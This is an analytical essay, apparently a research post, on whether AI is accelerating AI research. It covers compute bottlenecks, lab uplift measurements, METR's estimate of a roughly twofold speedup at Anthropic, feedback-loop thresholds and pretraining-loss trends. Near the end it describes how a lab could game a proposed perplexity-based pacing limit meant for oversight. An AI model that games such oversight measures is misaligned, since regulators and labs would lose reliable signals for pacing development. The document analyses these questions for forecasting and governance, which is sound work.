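A worse problem is that Whitfill and Wu had no yearly data on experimental compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every company in every year. This assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments in advance, and they warn that it could make the estimate based on that number badly wrong. Denain and Wu's figures for OpenAI suggest that spending outside the final training runs was about nine times the cost of those runs, not a third. The error wouldn't matter if it were the same every year, but a ratio that changed over time would distort σ. Neither estimate should change anyone's view much.

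Labs could measure how labour and computing affect progress by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of each. Cunningham and colleagues suggest the much less expensive method of asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both.

### Do small experiments predict large ones?

A lab could avoid much of the computing bottleneck by learning more from small experiments. If a test at a thousandth of the full size reliably predicts the full-sized result, a lab can run a thousand useful tests with the computing power of one full-sized run. Scaling laws already make some of these predictions possible for pretraining, and Chan and colleagues think more research could produce better methods.

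To remove the bottleneck, however, AI would have to keep getting better at predicting large runs from small ones. In Whitfill and Wu's model, a fixed ability to predict runs a thousand times larger raises the number of useful experiments once but doesn't change the condition for an explosion. More efficient algorithms alone don't remove the bottleneck either, because they reduce the computing needed for experiments and for full-sized training in the same proportion.

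Extrapolation has also failed before. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues published scaling laws that implied labs should use most of their extra computing to train bigger models and relatively little to train on more data. Two years later, the team behind a model called Chinchilla found that parameters and data should grow in equal proportion. Other researchers traced the mistake partly to the small size of the models in the earlier work. The two approaches perform about equally well at the scales Kaplan's team tested, and differ only in larger runs.

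*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) argues that most past progress was like this. An earlier study estimated that better algorithms made pretraining 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues took a small transformer, removed or replaced its improvements one at a time, and measured how much more computing it needed to reach the same loss. Most of the improvements made training less than twice as efficient. Their gains also overlapped, so although the separate gains, including the switch to the transformer itself, multiply to 21.7, together they made training only 7.9 times as efficient.

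The larger gains appeared when they varied the scale. They compared transformers with LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time. The transformer was about 8 times as efficient at reaching an easy target and 29 times as efficient at reaching a harder one. The advantage over LSTMs grows to 352-fold when extrapolated to the computing budgets of 2023. The Chinchilla recipe multiplies that by 3.7 and everything else by 2.6, for a total of about 3,400. Measured in logarithms, 88% of the total comes from the switch to transformers and the Chinchilla recipe, both of which become more valuable with scale.

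The 352 figure is a long extrapolation from small models, since the largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters. A slightly different trend for LSTMs would change it a lot. The study also stops at 2023 and includes no experiments on training data, so it provides little evidence about reinforcement learning or agents. But the growing advantage appears within the measured range, and it casts doubt on the standard picture of steady algorithmic progress.

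The measured rate of progress also depends on the older model used for comparison. If labs keep using more computing power, today's transformers gain about 63% a year in efficiency relative to an LSTM, even if nobody invents anything, but they gain nothing relative to a slightly simpler transformer. Measured efficiency could therefore keep rising steadily, as forecast, after labs had stopped finding better methods.

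This evidence supports Lambert's case better than his own remarks about company politics do. If an idea's value depends on scale, a fixed stock of chips limits the benefit even after someone has found the idea. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability is min(A, T)·T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. With T fixed at 10, raising A from 1 to 10 raises capability from 10 to 100. Raising A further has no effect until the lab buys more chips.

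They also offer a good reply, which is that labs may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they expected to have more computing every year. Labs had little reason to look for methods that make the most of a fixed amount, though academic groups with few chips do. An AI that had to improve itself on fixed computing would look for them too. Nobody knows how much there is to find, because the labs with the most talent have never needed to look.

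### Months of training

Even a lab with plenty of chips has to wait for a large training run to finish. Epoch AI found that the training time of leading language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. Runs longer than about nine months aren't worthwhile, because a rival who starts later can use better chips and methods. Labs will reach that length around 2027 if the trend continues. Longer runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training scale since 2018, so growth may slow once runs stop getting longer, unless labs put more chips on each run.

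The same reasoning suggests that training time is a somewhat flexible limit. The faster methods improve, the sooner a long run becomes outdated, so a lab in the middle of an intelligence explosion would choose shorter ones. A tenfold gain in efficiency lets it train a model as good as its last one in nine days instead of three months. But to get a much better model from the same chips, it has to train for longer than nine days, giving up some of the time saved.

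### Better models pay for more chips

The analysis so far assumes a fixed amount of computing, but labs are clearly adding more. Better models bring in revenue, which pays for more chips, which are used to make better models. Cunningham and colleagues include this loop in their condition for self-sustaining acceleration, and it can determine whether the condition is met. For example, if the loop through algorithms has a strength of 0.7 and the loops through money add 0.4, neither would sustain an acceleration alone, but together they would because their sum is above 1.

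This weakens the most defensible version of Lambert's forecast, in which AI's feedback is real but progress depends on outside money. Money that arrives because the models improved isn't really outside the feedback loop, and Anthropic's revenue now covers much more of its computing costs. From press reports, Epoch AI estimated that the company spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.7 billion on inference compute in 2025, against revenue of $4.5 billion, or about $1.50 of computing for each dollar earned. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026, or 55 cents of computing for each dollar. The categories may not match exactly, but the change is too large for that to explain it.

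However, the loop is too slow to drive a takeoff that lasts only months, because making the chips and building the data centres takes years. The loop is also getting too big to speed up easily. According to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), the largest cloud companies expected to invest nearly $700 billion in 2026 and still couldn't meet demand. Epoch AI puts investment in AI at close to $1 trillion a year, and argues that building computing capacity much faster would require dramatic economic changes. The leading labs can still grow for a while by taking a larger share of the world's AI computing, since most of it probably goes to uses other than frontier AI.

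Money is a weaker constraint for now. In August Epoch AI concluded from a study of Anthropic that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in frontier computing. But in June it had expected investment by five large technology companies to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026, after which they would need to borrow or draw on savings.

### Will investors squeeze research?

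Lambert questions whether labs can afford to keep giving research a constant share of their computing as the total grows, especially once they go public and investors look harder at their basic economics.

Some evidence suggests that R&D's share of computing is already falling. R&D took about 74% of OpenAI's computing budget in 2024, according to Epoch AI. For 2025, Epoch AI cites a projection of about $9 billion for R&D compute, and its later work on chip users implies total compute spending of roughly $17 billion, so the share would be a little over half. The size of the drop is uncertain because these numbers come from different reports. Epoch AI also thinks market pressure led OpenAI to train GPT-5 with less computing than GPT-4.5 instead of taking longer to scale up. Axios reported in April that investors had come to prefer Anthropic's more disciplined spending to OpenAI's.

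Lambert is probably right about research's share of compute, but research compute can grow even as its share falls. OpenAI's R&D compute spending still rose by about 80% between those two years. If a lab triples its total compute and halves the share for research, its researchers have 50% more than before. To keep research compute constant while the total triples each year, the lab would have to cut the share by two thirds every year, from 54% to 18% and then to 6%. A lab that competes on the quality of its models is unlikely to do that.

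*We must pay Google the difference* (Dina, 2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus lists $518 billion of computing contracts that the company largely cannot cancel, about 13 years' worth at its third-quarter spending rate. Investors can press the company to use those chips for paying customers, but they can't easily make it buy fewer. If demand is lower than expected, the company will still have to pay for the chips, and research is an obvious use for them.

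### Brakes that people apply on purpose

Politics outside the companies can also slow the supply of computing. Cunningham and colleagues cite *The Economist*'s report that local opposition ended at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and that cancellations over three years totalled $85 billion. That total is about an eighth of what the largest cloud companies planned to invest in 2026 alone, and developers can sometimes build elsewhere. Local opposition is so far a modest obstacle, but it could do real damage if it grows. Rules that delay the release of new models would have a similar effect, because a lab that can't sell its best model has less to spend on chips.

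Some lab leaders want stronger limits. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, co-wrote Chan and colleagues' paper. The group asks governments to consider requiring safety measures before a lab continues to develop or deploy automated research systems, and capping how much capabilities may increase within a given period. It also proposes preparing ways to pause particular research workloads in data centres. The group warns that a government could abuse badly designed rules to slow every company except a favoured one.

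On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that labs agree on evolving limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). A lab would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Pachocki suggested measuring progress by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He offered to collaborate but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He added that limiting perplexity would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model more capable without improving its predictions of text.

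These proposals give Lambert's conclusion some practical support, since people could choose to keep progress gradual, but they don't support his reasons for it. A shortage of chips slows every lab whether or not its leaders want to slow down, while an agreed limit works only as long as rivals keep to it. The people proposing limits probably don't expect friction alone to keep progress gradual, since they would then have little need for a limit.

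## How much does AI speed up AI research today?

Much of the urgency behind calls for limits comes from signs that AI is already speeding up the labs' own work. Anthropic and OpenAI published several measurements of this in 2026, with results ranging from 26% of research work to a hundredfold rise in computing. The results vary so much because some measure how much AI a lab uses, some measure how much code it produces, and others measure *uplift*, which is how many times more a researcher gets done with AI than without it. Lambert's argument is about how fast the models themselves improve, which can increase far less than any of these measures.

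### Eight times as much code

As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. The share had been a few per cent before the company released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. Anthropic counts only the lines it can trace to Claude, which misses some, and other software generated part of the rest, so people probably type well under 20%.

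The number of lines of code a typical engineer merged per day stayed flat from 2021 to 2024, but by the second quarter of 2026 it was eight times the 2024 level. Anthropic calls the eightfold increase "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity.

Thomas Kwa of METR has modelled what the eightfold rise implies for research, which depends on how much other work holds coding back. Suppose researchers spend half their time coding and half on reading, planning and analysis, and every project needs both in fixed proportions. If coding became instant, they could finish twice as many projects, which would contain twice as much code. To produce eight times as much code, they would have had to spend at least seven eighths of their time coding before AI. It's much more likely that people now produce code they wouldn't have bothered with before.

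Eight times as much code could produce a fairly modest gain in research. If extra code can partly make up for a shortage of other work, with an elasticity of substitution of 1, research output rises 2.8-fold when coding is half of the research effort and 1.7-fold when it is a quarter.

Anthropic gives an example of such extra work. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years, but without Claude nobody would have done the job. Counting it as four years of saved labour would therefore exaggerate how much Claude sped up the research Anthropic had already planned.

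Sometimes AI does save labour that a lab needed. Willison transcribed a video that Anthropic made for investors before its stock market listing. In it, co-founder Tom Brown says that adapting Claude to a new kind of chip used to take dozens of engineers several months, and that Mythos did it for AMD's chips in three days with almost no human help. That is an enormous speed-up, but Anthropic chose the example for a sales pitch, and labs don't adopt a new kind of chip very often.

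### A quarter of the research

In September Anthropic proposed a measure that covers more than code. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of the company's AI research is done by AI. The Chinese technology site IT之家 described the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic collected about 15,000 model-development tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents for July 2026, and sorted them into a hierarchy with 378 categories at the most detailed level. Claude investigated how staff and AI carried out each kind of task. A separate Claude then rated each kind from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (full autonomy) on a scale devised by Epoch AI.

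At level 4, AI does most of a task from a high-level request, and a person only supervises. Claude led about 26% of the work at this level in August. It did none of the work fully autonomously, but more than 90% involved at least close collaboration with AI. Chan and colleagues put the earlier AI-led share at 1% in March, while IT之家 puts it below 1% in February.

A modest improvement in reliability could produce a rise as steep as 1% to 26% in five months, because the scale has steps. Once a model becomes reliable enough that people stop intervening in a common kind of task, the whole category moves up a level. The ratings of Claude also came from Claude, a problem Anthropic could reduce by having people check a sample.

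The percentage doesn't measure how much faster the research goes. If the AI-led work had previously taken 26% of staff time and now took none, and nothing else had changed, research would be 1.35 times as fast. The real gain could be larger, because AI also helps with most of the remaining work, or smaller, because supervising takes time and the tasks Claude leads may already have been quick.

### What OpenAI's researchers spend on agents

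OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) mainly reports usage. By mid-August the median member of its research organisation was using more than $600 of inference a day on coding agents, and a member at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000. These amounts are calculated at the API prices that outside customers pay. The figures include people who manage projects or build infrastructure, as well as those who design experiments.

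According to Willison, OpenAI's chart shows median spending rising from close to zero in February to about $150 a day in June. It stayed near that level into July, then rose to about $600 by late August. He guesses that the jump came when employees got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, much of the increase came from one better model, which may also have cost more per token.

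Before June, OpenAI's agents ran for fewer total hours than its researchers worked. By mid-August, they were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every human working day. Agents can spend hours on a wrong approach, though, so an hour of their time isn't equivalent to an hour of a researcher's. Over the last six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

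High-level planning remained a minimal share of what the agents wrote. Anthropic found something similar when it tested whether Claude could choose a better next step than its researchers. As a check, it also tried 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong choice, and in those cases the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

OpenAI gave its most dramatic figure when it launched GPT-5.6 in July. In the announcement, which Cunningham and colleagues quote, OpenAI said the share of its research compute used for coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. A share can't exceed 100%, so it must have started at 1% or less. A rise from 0.1% to 10% would be a major change in how OpenAI does research, but a rise from 0.01% to 1% would hardly affect the compute budget. Outsiders can't tell these cases apart without knowing the actual share.

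OpenAI presumably thinks its coding agents are worth the computing they use, since the same chips could otherwise run experiments or serve customers. That use of computing is some evidence that the agents are valuable, but poor evidence of how much they speed up research. In the OpenAI figures that Naam cites, researchers' token use grew far faster than the number of experiments they ran. OpenAI says experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but notes that its available computing had also grown significantly. It expects overall progress to lag behind its usage figures.

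A drop in demand for human technical support at OpenAI may be more informative than the company's more striking observations. Researchers now post fewer questions in a main internal support channel, and as far as the company knows, they haven't moved to another channel staffed by people. Several teams have seen attendance fall at the sessions where they helped researchers fix broken experiments, and one has stopped holding them. These changes can't be converted into a speedup multiplier, but they suggest that agents are removing delays researchers used to face.

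### What researchers think they gain

In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams, which avoids the problem of counting lines or tokens. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. Anthropic asked about the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude most of the cleanup that nobody would otherwise have done. It finds the result plausible but expects that the true uplift was somewhat lower.

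A survey of technical workers that METR published in May found smaller self-reported gains, of 1.4 to 2 times (Cunningham et al.). Part of the difference could be real, since Anthropic's researchers had early access to a stronger model and know better than most how to use it. But respondents in both surveys had to estimate how much they would have done without AI, and people are not good at this.

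The best-known evidence comes from a 2025 METR trial with 16 experienced open-source developers. METR randomly allowed or forbade AI use on each of their 246 tasks. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, but the developers believed afterwards that AI had cut their time by 20%, so they overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5.

The slowdown is out of date, because the trial used tools from early 2025, before agents could work for hours by themselves, but the misjudgement is still relevant. If Anthropic's staff overestimated by the same factor, their reported fourfold uplift would really be about 2.7-fold. There's no particular reason to expect the same factor, and it's harder to imagine a large gain that isn't there than a small one, but the trial is a good reason not to take a self-reported multiplier literally.

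METR (2026) has criticised Anthropic's use of surveys before. In May it reviewed the company's February risk report, which relied partly on a survey of how staff used Anthropic's models. METR thought the results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. It cited the sample size, the framing and coarseness of the questions, and its own experience that people give poorly calibrated answers to such surveys.

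Even if the fourfold uplift estimate is accurate, the effect would differ from having staff who work four times as fast. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog pointed out that sped-up people without AI would still write less code than ordinary people with it, because writing code by hand would remain laborious, and they would spend the extra time on other kinds of work. AI speeds up some activities enormously and others hardly at all, so it changes the kind of work a researcher produces as well as the amount.

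Labour is also only one input to research. If labour and experimental compute have equal weights, four times the labour doubles research effort when the elasticity of substitution between them (σ) is 1, and raises it 1.6-fold when σ is 0.5. Duplicated work can then reduce the effect on progress. If λ, the exponent that accounts for duplication, is between 0.6 and 1, a true fourfold uplift would make progress 1.3 to 2 times as fast across these two values of σ.

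### What METR found inside Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the most direct estimate of how fast progress has become. METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic, using the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment for the work, though Anthropic supplied free tokens.

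Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. The estimate relies on Anthropic's own version of the ECI, on which progress since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses give 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR says it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

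METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If progress is twice as fast as before and AI supplies 80% of the increase, progress would have been 1.2 times as fast without AI, so AI multiplies the pace by about 1.7. If progress is 1.3 or 3 times as fast, which are METR's outer values, the multiplier is 1.2 or 2.1. AI's full effect may be slightly larger, because researchers already had some help from it in the earlier period.

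An effect of this size is compatible with the fourfold self-reported uplift, after allowing for scarce experimental compute and duplicated work. It is also close to Anthropic's own view. In its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026). The private version was less definite, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Anthropic's central estimate was a speedup just below twofold, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a speedup above twofold plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

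The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number, but it mattered for Anthropic's safety commitments. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

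The public can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The twofold estimate is therefore best treated as the judgement of outsiders with unusual access, which is stronger evidence than a staff poll but weaker than a published measurement.

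In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) points to another of METR's findings, that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This counts against the view that the three frictions have already stopped the gains from growing, but less against Lambert's view, since in March he expected at least a year of rapid progress.

### Is the loop strong enough to sustain itself?

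Research can be twice as fast without being on course for an explosion. The important question is whether each improvement in AI speeds up research enough to produce another improvement of the same size, with no growth in staff or chips. Cunningham and colleagues express this as a product of three quantities:

r·e·k > 1

Here r is the returns to research, e is the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on the ECI, and k is the number of points that efficiency gains bring.

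They set r at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and the inputs to research have each roughly tripled every year. They set k at 6.5, the slope of a line fitted to models' ECI scores against the natural logarithm of their training compute. With this slope, a 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points, and a doubling adds about 4.5. The condition then becomes e > 1/6.5, or about 15%.

At exactly that threshold, a model that is one point better raises research effort by 15%. With r at 1, this eventually raises algorithmic efficiency by 15%, which makes the next model one point better again. If the gain in research effort is smaller, each round adds less than the one before. In Cunningham and colleagues' example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so adopting it would have had to make Anthropic's research 15% more productive to reach the threshold.

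The estimate of the actual gain starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released alongside Claude Code in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown any uplift in engineering. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. If uplift rose from 1x to 4x over those 16 points, it grew by about 9% per point (the sixteenth root of 4 is about 1.09), well below the 15% needed. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

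At 9% per point, the product of the three quantities is 0.56, so an extra point produces only a little over half a point in the next round. If r is 1, about 44% of each proportional gain in efficiency fails to turn into research effort, which puts a number on the loss that Lambert left unquantified.

The result depends heavily on two uncertain inputs. In the next table, the case from Cunningham and colleagues is a fourfold uplift with r at 1, and the other entries are new calculations using their formula. The r values of 1.2 and 1.9 are the lowest and highest of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates.

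| Uplift gained over 16 ECI points | Gain per point | Strength of loop if r = 1 | If r = 1.2 | If r = 1.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4-fold | 2% | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| 2-fold | 4% | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| 4-fold | 9% | 0.56 | 0.68 | 1.07 |
| **Gain per point needed** | | **15%** | **13%** | **8%** |

The loop sustains itself only with the highest uplift and the highest r. A twofold uplift, at the top of METR's survey range, leaves it far below the threshold in every column. Even if Anthropic's staff do get four times as much done, the twofold row may be the right one, because computing power for experiments hasn't grown fourfold as a result.

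Other assumptions would make the loop stronger. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency triples each year, but they also cite an estimate of tenfold a year for the whole process of building a model, including post-training. Using that estimate, if research inputs still tripled each year, r would be about 2.1 and the threshold about 7%. However, OpenAI's 100-fold rise in coding inference suggests that research inputs may now be more than tripling each year, which would lower r.

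The 9% is also an average, while the loop depends on the gain from the latest point. Suppose the first twelve points doubled researchers' output and the last four doubled it again. Each of the last four would have added about 19%, enough to pass the threshold even if r is 1. Cunningham and colleagues say there is ample evidence that the gain per point has been rising. Their data can't show how fast, especially because the 16 points come from Opus 4.8 and the fourfold uplift comes from a poll about a different model, Mythos Preview.

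They also outline a way to estimate e without relying on researchers' beliefs. If a lab spends its money efficiently, raising an input by 1% raises research effort by 1% times that input's share of the research budget. Older estimates of the trade-off between training and inference suggest that one more ECI point is equivalent to 15 to 30% more inference compute. So if running agents takes 10% of the research budget, a point adds only 1.5 to 3% to research effort. For a point to add 15%, agents would have to take at least half of the budget. If r is 1.9, the required share would be between about a quarter and a half.

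OpenAI's usage figures could be useful here. Growth in spending on agents doesn't show whether the self-improvement loop is close to sustaining itself. Agents' share of the whole research budget would be a good clue, but Cunningham and colleagues found almost no data on it.

### Do the labs know something the public doesn't?

In September, Lambert (2026) asked in *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain* what the labs might be seeing when they announce that RSI is close. Denain, who leads Epoch AI's Insights team, didn't think their published figures were very strong evidence that self-sustaining acceleration or the full automation of AI researchers' jobs was imminent. He was most struck by OpenAI's spending chart, which showed researchers' use of its coding agent Codex roughly doubling every month, and he took it as some evidence that they get a lot of value from the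 tool. But part of the rise might only reflect researchers switching from ChatGPT, which they may have used heavily before. Either way, he didn't see strong evidence of a software intelligence explosion within six months.

Lambert wondered how much of the growing alarm at the labs came from evidence and how much from changes in their culture. Denain could imagine private data that would justify the alarm, such as a pretraining team seeing the efficiency gains from its experiments suddenly surge before any finished model reflected them. He didn't currently think that staff at OpenAI or Anthropic had seen something specific that warranted much more alarm, though he stressed that he couldn't know. He also thought the public evidence already made AI's effect on AI research worth tracking.

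METR's staff have since seen some of Anthropic's private data and roughly estimate a twofold acceleration, though they are very uncertain. The public figures alone could not establish an effect that large. The estimate still fits Denain's reading better than the idea that insiders have already seen an intelligence explosion begin.

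## Is AI progress a straight line, an exponential or something faster?

Researchers can work faster without their models improving any faster, so the rate of model improvement is a better test of Lambert's forecast. The most useful public records track the length of task a model can complete, how well it predicts text, and its combined score on many benchmarks. Each shows a speed-up at some point since 2024, but its timing and size differ between records.

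### What would count as acceleration

An ability that doubles every six months grows about 1,000-fold in five years, but this is exponential growth, not acceleration, because the doubling time stays the same. In linear growth each doubling takes twice as long as the last, while in faster-than-exponential growth each takes less time.

A doubling time can also drop once and then stay constant. In that case, something has sped up progress, but the doubling time doesn't keep falling as it would in a self-amplifying loop.

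Cunningham and colleagues' test for self-sustaining acceleration is stricter because it requires staff and chips to stay fixed. Labs keep adding both, so no public record can directly show that AI progress passes the test. A shrinking doubling time might mean that AI is improving AI, or only that a lab has started spending more.

### Longer and longer tasks

METR introduced its time horizon in the 2025 paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al.). METR timed people with relevant expertise on a set of mostly software tasks, then gave the same tasks to AI models. For each model, it fitted a curve relating the chance of success to the time people needed. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success, measured by how long the task takes a person rather than how long the model runs.

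The horizon grew from two seconds for GPT-2, from 2019, to about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025. That is between ten and eleven doublings in six years, or about one every seven months.

In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues estimated in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. At the older pace, the roughly one-hour horizon of March 2025 would have grown to only about seven hours by then. The comparison is rough because the tasks have changed, but growth measured in hours is far from a straight line.

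However, the doubling time seems to have dropped once, not continuously. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, had already found growth of about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. A doubling every 3.6 months is the same rate. So the record looks like one exponential followed by a steeper one, and the change began when coding agents were still too weak to do much AI research. This record alone is therefore poor evidence of a self-improvement loop that keeps getting stronger, though a single fitted rate could hide a more recent change, and the labs' unreleased models are missing.

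The faster pace doesn't seem to come from METR's method. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) redid the analysis allowing for errors in the estimates of how long tasks take humans, some of which are based on only a few attempts. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons are much less certain. A systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would change them by a factor of 2.3, so the 27-hour horizon could be 12 or 62 hours. That wouldn't affect the doubling time, because it would scale every horizon by the same factor.

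If METR recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, their quick times would make those tasks look shorter than they are for a typical expert, and the true growth would be even faster than METR's figure. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to check for this bias.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found a different distortion, using 228 tasks and 26 models. Among tasks that take humans between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer ones are hardly any more difficult for AI. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models had passed this range by early 2025, so the distortion can't explain their fast growth since then. It more likely exaggerated the earlier growth.

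METR has more trouble measuring work that a computer can't check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises an *MIT Technology Review* article about two such tests. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Kinniment and colleagues find improvement on hard-to-score tasks, but a time horizon requires a clear line between success and failure. Very long tasks are also hard to calibrate, because METR has to estimate how long some of them would take a person.

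These gaps support Lambert's case because they are what we would expect if agents were much better at raising a checkable score than at research judgement. They also mean that the fastest-growing measure covers the work he already expected AI to do well.

### The sudden fall in pretraining loss

OpenAI's pretraining record shows a sharper and more recent break. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published on 22 November, compares how well the base models OpenAI has trained since GPT-3.5 predict the same sample of OpenAI's code. The company had kept that sample out of their training data.

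The measure is log-perplexity, another name for pretraining loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, calculates it by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, then averaging over all the tokens. A model that always gave the right token a 50% chance would score 0.69, and one that always gave it 60% would score 0.51.

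Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 OpenAI models. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. This means the typical probability of the correct token grew by about 2% a year in the first period and about 17% a year in the second. The ratio between the two rates depends on how one fits the trend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as roughly four to ten times.

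Scaling laws would lead us to expect the opposite. They describe loss as a power law, L = a·C^(−b), where C is training compute. Suppose b is 0.05 and a lab increases its compute tenfold each year. The loss then falls by about 11% a year. Starting from 1, it falls by 0.109 in the first year, 0.097 in the second and 0.086 in the third. No model can predict text perfectly, so some of the loss can never go away, which makes the later gains smaller still.

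To make the loss fall seven times as fast under this law, a lab would have to multiply the growth rate of its effective compute by at least seven. If effective compute had been tripling every year, it would now have to grow more than 2,000-fold a year. Growth that fast is so implausible that the earlier, slower line probably wasn't following the law.

OpenAI's individual models suggest the same. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had almost the same loss, although OpenAI released them nearly three years apart. Only the unusually large GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss in that period. OpenAI's progress during that time came mostly from post-training, and its base models began to improve again with GPT-5.3. So the sevenfold figure combines a fast 2026 with several unusually slow years before it.

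The measurement could also be off. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokens are longer, there is more to predict in each one, so the loss per token can rise even when the model is no worse. That could have hidden some progress before 2026, but it couldn't have caused the fall in 2026. Mowshowitz reports that Ord suspects the curve's shape is a measurement artifact, but doubts it himself. OpenAI also admits that its sample is small, according to Mowshowitz, but the recent fall is large enough that it is hard to dismiss as noise.

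### Anthropic's curve and the benchmark scores

Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was fairly flat, so it had less catching up to do. The companies used different test data, so nobody can compare the two curves point by point.

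Kaplan's objection that loss misses much of what makes a model capable also explains why loss gives such a different picture from the benchmarks. At Anthropic, large-scale reinforcement learning greatly raised capability but hardly changed the loss. OpenAI's models show the same pattern. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. That 22-point difference is about what a 30-fold increase in training compute would bring, based on the slope that Cunningham and colleagues fitted to the ECI.

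*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example of how a lab could game the measure. The lab could train a very capable model that never produces the letter Z. The model would give every Z in the test a probability of zero, so its perplexity would be infinite. An auditor would notice that trick but might miss a subtler one. Gaming is a bigger concern for a limit on AI than for OpenAI's past results, because the company had less reason to distort the measure before it became a proposed standard.

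According to Techkoll, METR found no matching early-2026 break in benchmark scores, either in the ECI or in its own METR Capability Index. The top score on Epoch AI's list rose from 147.1 for o3 in April 2025 to 153.1 for Gemini 3 Pro in November, and then to 158.6 for GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026. The first gain is equivalent to 10 points a year and the second to 19. But the second covers less than four months, and each score is uncertain by two or three points, so the true pace may not have changed.

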